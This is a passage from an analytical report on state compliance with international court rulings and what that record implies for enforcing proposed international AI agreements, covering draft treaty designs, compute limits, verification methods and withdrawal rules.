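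*Avena* was a different kind of failure, because the president wanted to comply. American police had not told the Mexican prisoners that they could contact their consulate, as a treaty required. The ICJ ordered the United States to review their cases "by means of its own choosing", which did not require releasing anyone. In 2005 President George W. Bush told state courts to carry out the judgment. Texas objected, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that the ICJ's judgment was not enforceable federal law and that the president could not make it so without Congress. Congress did not act, and Texas executed José Medellín that August.

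A review hearing is a trivial expense for a country as rich as the United States. But the decision was up to Texas, whose politicians had little to gain from satisfying a court in The Hague. Oklahoma's governor, by contrast, had commuted the death sentence of another of the 51 prisoners within weeks of the judgment. *Avena* is best understood as partial compliance by a country with divided authority, much like the trade cases in which Congress had to change a law.

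The South China Sea case concerned China's territorial ambitions. The Philippines sued after China took control of Scarborough Shoal, a fishing ground about 200 kilometres from the Philippine coast. China boycotted the proceedings, and its foreign ministry called the award "null and void". Rodrigo Duterte, the Philippine president at the time, then put the award aside to improve relations with China, which removed much of the pressure on China to comply. China has let Filipino fishermen back at times, as the award would require, but in 2023 the Philippine coastguard had to cut through a 300-metre floating barrier at the shoal. Because China can grant and withdraw this access as it likes, it is better evidence of bargaining than of compliance.

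China's refusal stands out. Webb found that states appeared to have complied in the other 14 law of the sea cases she counted, generally quite quickly. At least two of those, *Tominmaru* and *Louisa*, ended without requiring anything of the state sued, but the record is still good. She suggests that many of these disputes were technical and concerned a single question, such as where a boundary runs or whether to release a ship. The award against China raised much more sensitive questions.

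One of the 14 was *Arctic Sunrise*. In 2013 Russia seized the Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship of that name after a protest at an Arctic oil platform. Russia refused to take part in the arbitration and did not pay when the tribunal set damages in 2017. In May 2019 the Russian and Dutch governments announced a settlement under which Russia paid €2.7 million, half the award. Russia had released the crew and the ship years earlier, so the settlement cost it only a small sum.

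### Arrest warrants for leaders

The International Criminal Court (ICC), a separate court in The Hague, tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. It has no police, so its roughly 125 member states have to arrest suspects who enter their territory. Its warrants test whether other states will act against a powerful person when doing so might harm their own interests.

Member states of the International Criminal Court (ICC) have usually declined to arrest sitting leaders wanted by the court. The ICC issued warrants for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009 and 2010. He later visited several member states, including Chad, Kenya, South Africa and Jordan, and none arrested him. When he visited South Africa in 2015, a judge there ordered the government to keep him in the country until the South African court had decided the case, but officials let him fly home. A South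 African appeal court later held that the government had broken the law.

Leaders with more powerful allies have been at least as safe from arrest. In March 2023 the ICC issued a warrant for Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, over the deportation of Ukrainian children. The next year he made a state visit to Mongolia, an ICC member that depends on Russia for most of its fuel, and received a guard of honour. The court's judges ruled that Mongolia had breached its duty to arrest him, but they could do little more than report it to the other members. Hungary welcomed Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in April 2025, five months after the court issued a warrant for him, and announced during the visit that it would leave the ICC.

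The warrants have had some effect without an arrest. Putin stayed away from a summit in South Africa in August 2023, after months of argument there about whether the government would have to detain him. Leaders can also become easier to arrest after they leave office. In March 2025 the Philippines arrested Duterte, a former president at odds with his successor, and flew him to The Hague to face charges over killings in his campaign against drugs. His arrest depended on a change in domestic politics, as did the end of the Nicaragua dispute.

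### Do great powers ignore courts?

Great powers sometimes comply with international courts. The United States fully complied in most of the trade cases that Brewster and Chilton studied. Russia released the *Hoshinmaru*, and Bush tried to carry out *Avena* although his own government had argued against Mexico in The Hague. But no great power in the cases above complied promptly when a court told it to stop a military campaign or give up a strategic claim.

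Another reading is that great powers comply late and in part when they lose little by complying. This fits *Arctic Sunrise* well and the French nuclear tests less neatly. France continued testing in the atmosphere for two seasons after the interim order, then announced that it had finished. The ICJ decided in 1974 that Australia and New Zealand had got what they wanted, and closed the case. By then France was ready to test underground, so it could end atmospheric testing and keep its weapons. The lawsuit and protests across the Pacific may have hastened the change, but France would probably have made it anyway.

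The order on Iran fits the theory badly. The United States could have exempted medicine, food and aircraft parts with little harm to its economy or security, and it said that its rules already allowed humanitarian trade. Yet it treated the order as a reason to end the treaty on which Iran had based its case. Appearing to give way to Iran may have been very damaging politically, but if any refusal can count as proof of a hidden harm, the theory cannot predict which rulings a state will obey. A fair test would need an estimate, made before the ruling, of how much compliance would hurt and whom. Nine prominent cases are also too few, and too far from a random sample, to give a compliance rate.

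These governments also responded to cases against them by narrowing their consent to the court's jurisdiction. France withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in January 1974, while the nuclear tests case was pending. The United States did the same in 1985, during the Nicaragua case. In 2005, a year after *Avena*, it left the agreement that had allowed Mexico to sue, and in 2018, on the day of the court's order, it announced the end of its treaty with Iran. None of these withdrawals cancelled the case that had prompted it, but each made it harder for another state to bring a similar one.

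## What AI agreements ask of states and how they deal with breach

Great powers have often responded to lawsuits by narrowing their consent to be sued. Their promises about AI have not yet prompted this response, because nobody can sue over them. Outside EU law, no international agreement written for AI gives a court jurisdiction over disputes. The most detailed rules on breach are in draft treaties written by researchers, which no government has adopted.

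### The commitments that exist

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention requires governments to ensure that public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments must also address the risks from private companies' systems, but each can choose how. The convention does not cover national defence, and a government need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, before it takes effect.

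Each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. If two parties disagree about what the convention requires, they must seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means, which may include the conference. The convention gives no court the power to decide such disputes. A victim could still go to the European Court of Human Rights if the same conduct broke the European Convention on Human Rights, but the judges would be applying that older treaty.

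During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government published its own summary instead, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November, and China's State Council expected it "in" November. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese summary calls it AI. Neither difference matters much, but if the two sides later disputed what they had promised, they would have no agreed text to refer to.

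The incident channel comes closest to a treaty obligation. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The announcement by China's state news agency, *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. A government that did not report an accident could therefore say it hadn't thought the accident serious enough.

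On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to share methods of testing models through the dialogue. President Donald Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

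Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. An officer who spends a few seconds approving a list of targets drawn up by software would presumably count as involved.

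### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of a much more demanding treaty. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans until they know how to control it. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and offer the draft as an eventual goal.

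The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, slightly fewer than some leading models of mid-2025 needed. The government must report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance and let officials examine the training code and data. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing before it starts.

Chips face a limit too. The draft measures them against the H100, a leading Nvidia chip, and allows a cluster equivalent to at most 16 of these outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs up to 989 trillion calculations a second, so 16 of them running without a break would reach 10^22 in about a week but would take far longer to reach the outright ban:

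10^24 ÷ (16 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years

A cheater who stayed under the chip limit would therefore have to wait about two years for one banned model.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they cap calculations instead. They also think numerical limits prevent arguments over interpretation. The cap has the usual drawback of a precise order, since it could block harmless models, or let through dangerous ones as training methods improve. The draft therefore lets a technical body change the limits, subject to a veto by either government.

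*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Developers above a computing threshold would have to undergo audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Large models that passed the audits would be allowed. But a government told to pause could dispute whether the risk was unacceptable, which is harder to settle than whether a training run exceeded a computing limit.

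Both plans would require new national laws. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state must penalise banned research, much as the United States passed a law in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each state must also protect whistleblowers and their families. Contracts that forbid employees to report a breach would be void, and mistreating a whistleblower would itself break the treaty. These rules could give other governments an ally inside a suspected laboratory, although an engineer at a secret military site would still take a great risk by reporting a breach.

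### Who decides that a state has cheated

Suppose France suspects that an American company is training a banned model. Under the draft, it notifies the United States, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, allows ten days for an explanation. If France is not satisfied, it can take the matter to the treaty's Executive Council, which can ask for more documents, hold closed technical meetings and send inspectors to the suspected site. The United States would have to let the inspectors in within 24 hours.

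If the council finds a breach, it can require more monitoring or tighter restrictions, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend forcible measures, which the draft calls Protective Actions. The list does not include damages. States comply with orders to pay more readily than with most other orders, but payment would do little good here because it cannot undo the training of a dangerous model.

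The council's membership is the main weakness. It starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. Because the draft doesn't exclude a member from decisions about its own conduct, the United States could block both the inspection that France wanted and any finding against itself, and China could do the same. Trade law had a similar defect until 1995. Under the draft, the treaty's other members could raise concerns about the two most important parties but could not outvote them, while the council could act against France if the United States and China agreed.

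The Chemical Weapons Convention is tougher on this point, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, and the accused state has no vote. The convention also encourages its members to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice. The AI draft borrows the convention's consultations and sanctions but leaves out the court.

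Scher and colleagues chose this design partly because they think the treaty is worthless without the United States and China, and neither would be likely to join if others could outvote it. They also want decisions within days, which courts rarely manage, because they hope states will wait for a ruling before using force. Each of the two powers would run its own verification with satellites and other intelligence, so a veto could not necessarily keep a breach secret. But a government that discovered a breach would have to decide for itself how to respond.

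The veto does less damage before a training run starts. The draft requires inspectors from both countries to approve the run, so China can stop an American one by withholding its approval. After training has begun, the technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities, but the United States can veto the order.

### Protective Actions

If diplomacy fails, any member state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to, may act alone. It may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The draft requires these Protective Actions to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the state should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.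 It may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government, and other members promise not to retaliate.

More projects could become targets than the word "superintelligence" suggests, because the draft counts any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. A company that trained a translation program slightly over the limit would fit the definition, even though bombing it would be disproportionate.

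A state can attack without prior approval. The council reviews the attack afterwards and can treat an unjustified one like any other breach. But doing so again requires consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack was unnecessary.

Protective Actions go well beyond countermeasures, which must be peaceful and reversible. Scher and colleagues base them on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and argue that superintelligence may require states to strike first. The Charter recognises that right when an armed attack occurs, and the Charter prevails over other treaties. Many lawyers would therefore dispute that a training run could justify an air strike, even if the target's government had signed the draft.

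The historical precedents also involve weaker targets that could not threaten nuclear retaliation. Scher and colleagues cite the 2010 cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The United States and China can both threaten nuclear retaliation, so each would have good reason to doubt that the other would bomb its data centres. The draft's commentary acknowledges that precedents show only that governments can use such measures, not that the measures will work.

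### How a state leaves

The draft allows a state to withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, wording also found in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The state must give twelve months' notice and remove or disable all its large chip clusters during that time. After it leaves, other states may still take Protective Actions against it.

A government that leaves an AI agreement because it wants to build superintelligence is unlikely to give up the chips it needs. Human rights courts have faced a milder version of this problem, since Venezuela and Russia neglected duties that still legally bound them after they left. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the sanctions that followed did not stop its nuclear programme.

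Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that members give four months' notice of withdrawal. This is based on how long a country outside the agreement would need to build a data centre once it had obtained enough chips to catch up with the members. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the limits by the time the data centre opened. Four months is fairly short compared with other treaties' notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

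A long notice period before withdrawal gives the remaining members more time to prepare for a rival's exit. A short one makes secret cheating less tempting, because a worried government can soon leave openly. Finke considers an easy exit important partly because of the assumption that, if members cannot shut down one another's AI development, they comply mainly to protect their reputations. A government that feels trapped is then more likely to break the rules.

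A successful agreement also needs a way to end. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions under which AI development could safely continue. AI companies would have a strong interest in those conditions, and Finke expects them to put substantial effort into meeting any that are set, whether or not the danger has passed.

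### Breaches that nobody finds

A dispute procedure can start only after somebody suspects a breach. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), preventing undetected breaches requires inspectors to stop monitored data centres from breaking the rules, track new chips, and find existing chips that have been hidden. As AI methods improve, training a dangerous model takes fewer chips. A safeguard's "enforcement breaking point" is the level of computing power at which it no longer works.

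Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because a small site is hard to tell from an ordinary building. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. The draft treaty's limit for unmonitored clusters is 16 H100s, about 600 times lower.

The gap will matter more as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the calculations needed for a given ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 16 chips, running for the same length of time, in about six years:

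10,000 ÷ 3^t = 16, so t = ln 625 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 5.9 years

The draft bans research into better training methods partly to slow this decline. If the ban worked, the safeguards would last longer, but inspectors would also have to find out what small groups of researchers were doing.

Sales records can help find chips that satellites miss. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is, and most of the unidentified owners may have nothing to hide. But if a treaty came into force with hundreds of thousands of chips unaccounted for, each side would wonder whether the other had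 some of them.

### Building compliance into the technology

Some proposals try to make a breach impossible, so that nobody has to punish it. Finke mentions plans in which members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any member can halt AI development by withholding its key. As with the account that paid American claims against Iran, enforcement would not depend on the offender's cooperation at the time of the breach. But a government might withhold its key in an unrelated dispute, such as one over tariffs, and fear of this could keep states from joining.

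*Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that obey a government's instructions except when doing so would breach a chosen treaty. An agent running a data centre, for example, might refuse to start a banned training run. This could take the decision away from officials who were tempted to cheat. Other governments would still have to check that the agent worked this way and that nobody had replaced it. They would also need to agree on what any unclear wording in the treaty meant, a job states have usually given to negotiators or judges.

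### The obligations and the court remedies they resemble

The table compares what seven obligations require a state to do with the closest thing an international court orders or does. Unlike court-ordered remedies, many of these obligations would apply from the day a state joined an agreement.

| Obligation | Example | Closest court equivalent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Describe a large training run before it starts | Progress reports on provisional measures | The report may contain commercial or military secrets |
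| Notify | Warn another government of an AI incident | Symbolic remedy, such as publishing a judgment | The notice may reveal something the other side did not know |
| Admit inspectors | Open a suspected site within 24 hours | No remedy; a court's supervision visits come closest | The state gives access to a site it may consider vital to its security |
| Pause a training run | Obey an order from the treaty's technical body | Provisional measures | No final judgment has to follow, so the pause may have no end date |
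| Surrender chips | Give up hardware after a breach | Restitution of property | Nobody is getting back something the state took |
| Pass a licensing law | Require permission for large training runs | Structural remedy | The state has to change its law before anyone has broken the treaty |
| Pay | Contribute to the treaty's budget | Monetary remedy | The money runs the treaty and compensates nobody |

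The same obligation can involve different people in different countries. A ministry could report a training run largely on its own if the company had to give it the information, but in some countries it would first need a law requiring that. Scher and colleagues suggest that to make companies surrender chips, the United States government might have to use its power to take private property for public purposes, which requires it to compensate the owners. Congress would probably have to provide the money, and companies could challenge the seizure or the price in court. Even an order that named the exact number of chips could therefore depend on several veto players.

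A pause is the hardest obligation to classify. It could resemble the order Pakistan obeyed in the Jadhav case, which only required Pakistan to wait, or an order to halt an offensive, which is much harder to obey. The draft treaty puts the same limits on every member to keep a pause closer to the Jadhav order, but this will reassure a government only if it believes the others have stopped too.

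## How far the evidence from courts carries over to AI

The record of international courts is a guide to how states would treat an AI agreement only if three things are true:

- The agreement's obligations resemble the orders that courts give.
- The same causes affect whether states carry them out.
- States have about as long to comply as they have after a judgment.

An estimate that compliance takes eleven years carries over to AI only if all three conditions on this list hold, but some findings need only some of them. For example, a ministry that can act alone is quicker than one that has to wait for a legislature, and that should be true for AI whatever the deadline.

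Judges usually know what a state has done, and they can usually order something that repairs part of the harm. When a state breaks an AI agreement, the other parties may not know what it did, and they may have no way to repair any of the harm, even though many AI obligations resemble court orders on paper.

### The time available

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts for advanced AI much earlier on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

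If a tribunal had ruled against a state on the day of that forecast, the chance of full compliance by the end of 2027 would be about 10%, based on the Inter-American Court's average rate of 9% a year. That estimate is probably too high, since states are most likely to comply in the third year.

Delay also matters more when the technology is advancing quickly. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. At that pace, a state that took two years to comply could make as much progress as it once would have made in four.

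The forecast could easily be wrong. Lifland and colleagues now infer an acceleration from METR's estimate. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model put the chance of that acceleration below 4%, and they do not know why the model missed it. Their simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Even if the forecast is two years too early, the chance of compliance in time rises only to about a quarter, so the problem does not depend on the exact date.

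An agreement that worked would deliberately slow AI development, giving its members more time to settle disputes. They could wait a year for a ruling on a late report or an unpaid contribution, but not for one on a member that was training a banned model. A faster tribunal would not help much, because a state can ignore a quick order, as Russia did when the International Court of Justice (ICJ) issued one within three weeks of the invasion of Ukraine.

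### Finding out that a state has cheated

Most court cases start with something people can see, such as a prisoner or a tariff, whereas a banned training run may go unnoticed.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that the computing a developer declares is what the developer says it is and follows the rules, and that nobody is doing undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. The table lists the six methods the paper proposes.

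| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they do, for confidential analysis | A government may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Inspectors estimate the total computing and re-run parts of the declared work | Inspectors need separate computers that both sides trust |
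| Whistleblowers | Staff report breaches | Success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Whistleblowers and interviews need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. Baker and colleagues think such a government could probably evade the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers have made substantial progress on them.

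Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain how a data centre could show that it had not carried out a banned run. It would keep a register of its chips' work, inspectors would verify as much of this as they could, and the remaining chip time would have to be too short for a violation. The numbers leave little room for error. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. At full speed, a run of 10^24 calculations, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would take

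10^24 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 86,400) ≈ 11,700 chip-days

The run's 11,700 chip-days are about 4% of the month's total, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of that total. Real training runs never reach full speed, which gives inspectors some slack. But a developer could spread the run over a year, and the 11,700 chip-days would then be only 0.3% of the year's total.

Inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. According to Scher and Thiergart, the vast majority of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research. They thought engineers could design and test one version of a tamper-proof monitoring device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

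*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford review, reaches a more hopeful conclusion despite pessimistic assumptions. It finds that governments could verify many agreements without speculative technology, some of them with existing hardware. But it also expects rules for data centres to need a few years of serious effort, which could take governments past the date in the new forecast. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) still describes the available methods as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing.

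Hidden sites are harder to deal with. Developers are getting better at splitting one training run across several sites, so inspectors may have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. A government that hides a site will not declare it, and a United Nations (2025) brief on verification points out that self-reporting is no substitute for outside checks.

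Even perfect verification would show only that governments complied with an AI agreement, not that it worked, since a model under the limit could still be dangerous. Governments may also leave out whatever they cannot check. According to War on the Rocks, the test-ban treaty of 1963 excluded underground nuclear tests, which needed intrusive verification. An AI agreement that covered only large, visible data centres might have an excellent compliance record because, like other shallow treaties, it would require little of governments.

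A treaty can make some hidden breaches visible by treating a refusal to admit inspectors as a breach in itself. The refusal would be public, so the evidence from courts on open defiance would apply. That evidence is discouraging when the state is powerful and the site is important to it.

### What a ruling cannot undo

No court can recall an AI model that others have copied, whereas Greece could return land and Georgia could release a prisoner. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, stored in files. A tribunal could order a government to delete its copy, but copies in other countries would remain. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company soon trains an AI able to replace top researchers, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the weights.

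Some breaches are easier to reverse. A government can switch off chips, and a company can withdraw a model from its customers while it still has the only copy. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely.

Courts order provisional measures to prevent irreversible harm, and states have complied with about half of those ordered by the ICJ. States have a much better record of paying damages, but their record on provisional measures is a closer guide to how a state would treat an order to stop a training run.

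### Allies and opponents in the United States

An American president can act quickly against a few AI companies. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order used export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad, but it also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a probable misunderstanding and disagreed with the reasons for it, but the company complied, disabling both models for everyone late that evening.

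The case supports the finding that governments act soonest when the executive needs nobody else's agreement. It also means that the United States could not easily blame a failure to control its AI companies on lack of capacity. But the government wanted these models withdrawn, whereas a tribunal would often ask it to do something it did not want to do. The order also left the models in existence and did not stop anyone from training new ones.

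An executive can also reverse a decision quickly. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions within three weeks, although Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to government-approved American organisations. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the release of a new model at the administration's request.

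A lasting system of control would face more obstacles. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the order as arbitrary and said it used export-control law for a purpose Congress had not designed it for. Just Security argues that courts would immediately block compulsory licensing without a law behind it, which would give both judges and Congress the power to stop it. The administration has a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* considers it voluntary in name only and notes that the government has not published it. China could hardly rely on unpublished rules that the next president might drop.

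Companies can oppose enforcement or support it. According to Baker and colleagues, technology lobbyists seem to have dissuaded Congress from regulating by arguing that strict rules would give China the lead. That argument would be weaker if an agreement also bound China and Congress believed China was complying. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a clear and fair law, so it might support some enforcement. Companies also learn about one another's weaknesses. A report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, prompted the June order.

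State governments may be allies too, but the federal government has been trying to restrain them. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes a presidential order that told officials to list state AI laws that conflict with federal policy and refer them for a possible challenge in court. Public concern about AI could push politicians towards compliance, but the same voters may be more afraid of falling behind China. As Parente found with cases against the military, an election helps compliance only if voters want the government to comply.

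### Allies and opponents in China

China's government has at least as much control over its companies. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that opposes similar powers for the US government, says it can veto the AI products its citizens use. If China's leaders wanted to carry out a ruling, they would not risk losing a vote in the legislature or a case in an independent court.

Disputes between government bodies could still delay compliance, much as veto players do elsewhere, but these disputes would be harder for outsiders to follow. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army among the bodies with an interest in AI. None has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models.

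If China's leaders did not want to comply, few people there could press them to, because independent groups have much less freedom to act than in the United States. Supervision hearings had little effect in countries with a weak civil society, so similar hearings would probably achieve less in China than in most of Latin America. Research that explains compliance by the balance of domestic forces is generally less useful to American officials trying to predict China's behavior than to Chinese officials trying to predict that of the United States.

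### Arms control as a better comparison

One could object that arms control is a better guide than courts. Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties limit technology that governments consider vital to their security. They depend on inspectors to find what a state has hidden, and their history shows what happens after inspectors find it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under its statute, the director-general must pass any report of noncompliance to a board of 35 member states. If the board agrees that a state has not complied, it must report the state to the UN Security Council. Findlay (2016) explains in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* that in practice the board may or may not report the state. Board members are reluctant to report a fellow government and often ask for more inspections, and they have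 never agreed on a definition of noncompliance. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* calls the board's actions inconsistent in the cases of Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt.

Findlay counts eight significant cases from 1991 onwards. The cases of Romania, South Korea and Egypt, generally considered less serious, each needed only a single report. Those of Iraq, North Korea and Iran lasted more than a decade.

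An exile group exposed secret Iranian nuclear sites in August 2002. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), the International Atomic Energy Agency's board took until September 2005 to find Iran in noncompliance and until February 2006 to report it to the Security Council. Iran disregarded most of the council's demands. In July 2015, almost thirteen years after the exposure, it accepted strict limits on its nuclear program and extra inspections in return for relief from sanctions.

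Iran then kept to the deal for about three and a half years, including more than a year after the United States left it. The deal had a dispute procedure, but each government decided for itself whether Iran was complying. Iran and three European governments tried to use the procedure, but the Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that any government took action under it.

In June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in noncompliance, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran has not let inspectors back into them. The agency no longer knows what has happened to uranium that was close to weapons grade (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Inspectors have also not seen a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA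 increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). An attack on a data centre might similarly end inspections everywhere else in the country, and a government could move an AI model far more easily than uranium.

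The record on chemical weapons is similar. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 after finding that it had broken the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia supported Syria, and the Security Council did not agree on anything stronger. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions, but the organisation opened no official investigation.

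Arms control is a better guide than court rulings to detection and to rivalry between great powers, though the evidence from the two mostly agrees on those points. In both, states settle small matters quickly and serious ones slowly, and a powerful ally can block enforcement. But eight nuclear cases are too few to show whether clear wording or a hearing affects compliance, which researchers could at least test on hundreds of court orders. Arms inspectors also deal mainly with governments' own programmes, while an AI agreement would have to control private companies. Trade and human rights cases are more informative about controlling companies.

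The Iranian deal also gives some grounds for hope. Wasil argues that an AI agreement needs to last only long enough for researchers to learn how to control the technology. The deal's three and a half years of compliance would be a long time on the new forecast, though governments could not spend thirteen years arranging an AI agreement.

### Which findings carry over

Discouraging findings about compliance with courts carry over to AI more safely than encouraging ones. A government that takes ten years to change its criminal code will probably not give up a strategic advantage any faster, and one that pays a small award on time might still refuse to stop a training run. However, a state usually gains little by obeying a court, while it might limit AI because it fears losing control of the technology. Baker and colleagues point out that extreme shared risks have led rival powers to cooperate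 before, so if leaders came to share this fear, they might comply better than the court record suggests.

| Finding from the courts | How well it carries over | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The executive acts soonest when it can act alone | Strongly | It depends on how governments work, and the June order fits it |
| Great powers seldom stop a strategic activity promptly when a court tells them to | Strongly | The stakes are similar, and arms control points the same way |
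| States carry out clear orders somewhat more often than vague ones | Strongly, but the size of the effect is uncertain | Officials can exploit vague wording in any field |
| Groups that would lose from compliance can delay it | Strongly for the United States, weakly for China | American companies lobby openly, while disputes in China take place inside the state |
| Supervision hearings raise compliance | Weakly | They work best where campaigners are free and can see what the state has done |
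| States pay more readily than they reform | Weakly | A state might pay, but money cannot undo the training of a model |
| Most governments eventually comply with trade rulings | Not at all for serious breaches | Late compliance may be worthless |
| Average compliance rates and times | Not at all | The orders, the states and the deadlines are all different |

The finding about great powers is the least certain of those that apply strongly to AI, because it comes from a few prominent cases. The finding about the executive is based on much more data, but it predicts only how fast a government can act once it has decided to comply.

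## Designing AI commitments that states are likely to carry out

An invented case makes it easier to compare responses to a breach. Suppose that a country called Arland has joined an agreement that bans training runs of more than 10^25 calculations and requires governments to report large runs in advance. A company there starts a run of 3 × 10^25 on 20,000 H100 chips, and nobody reports it. If the chips work at 40% of their top speed, the company passes the limit after

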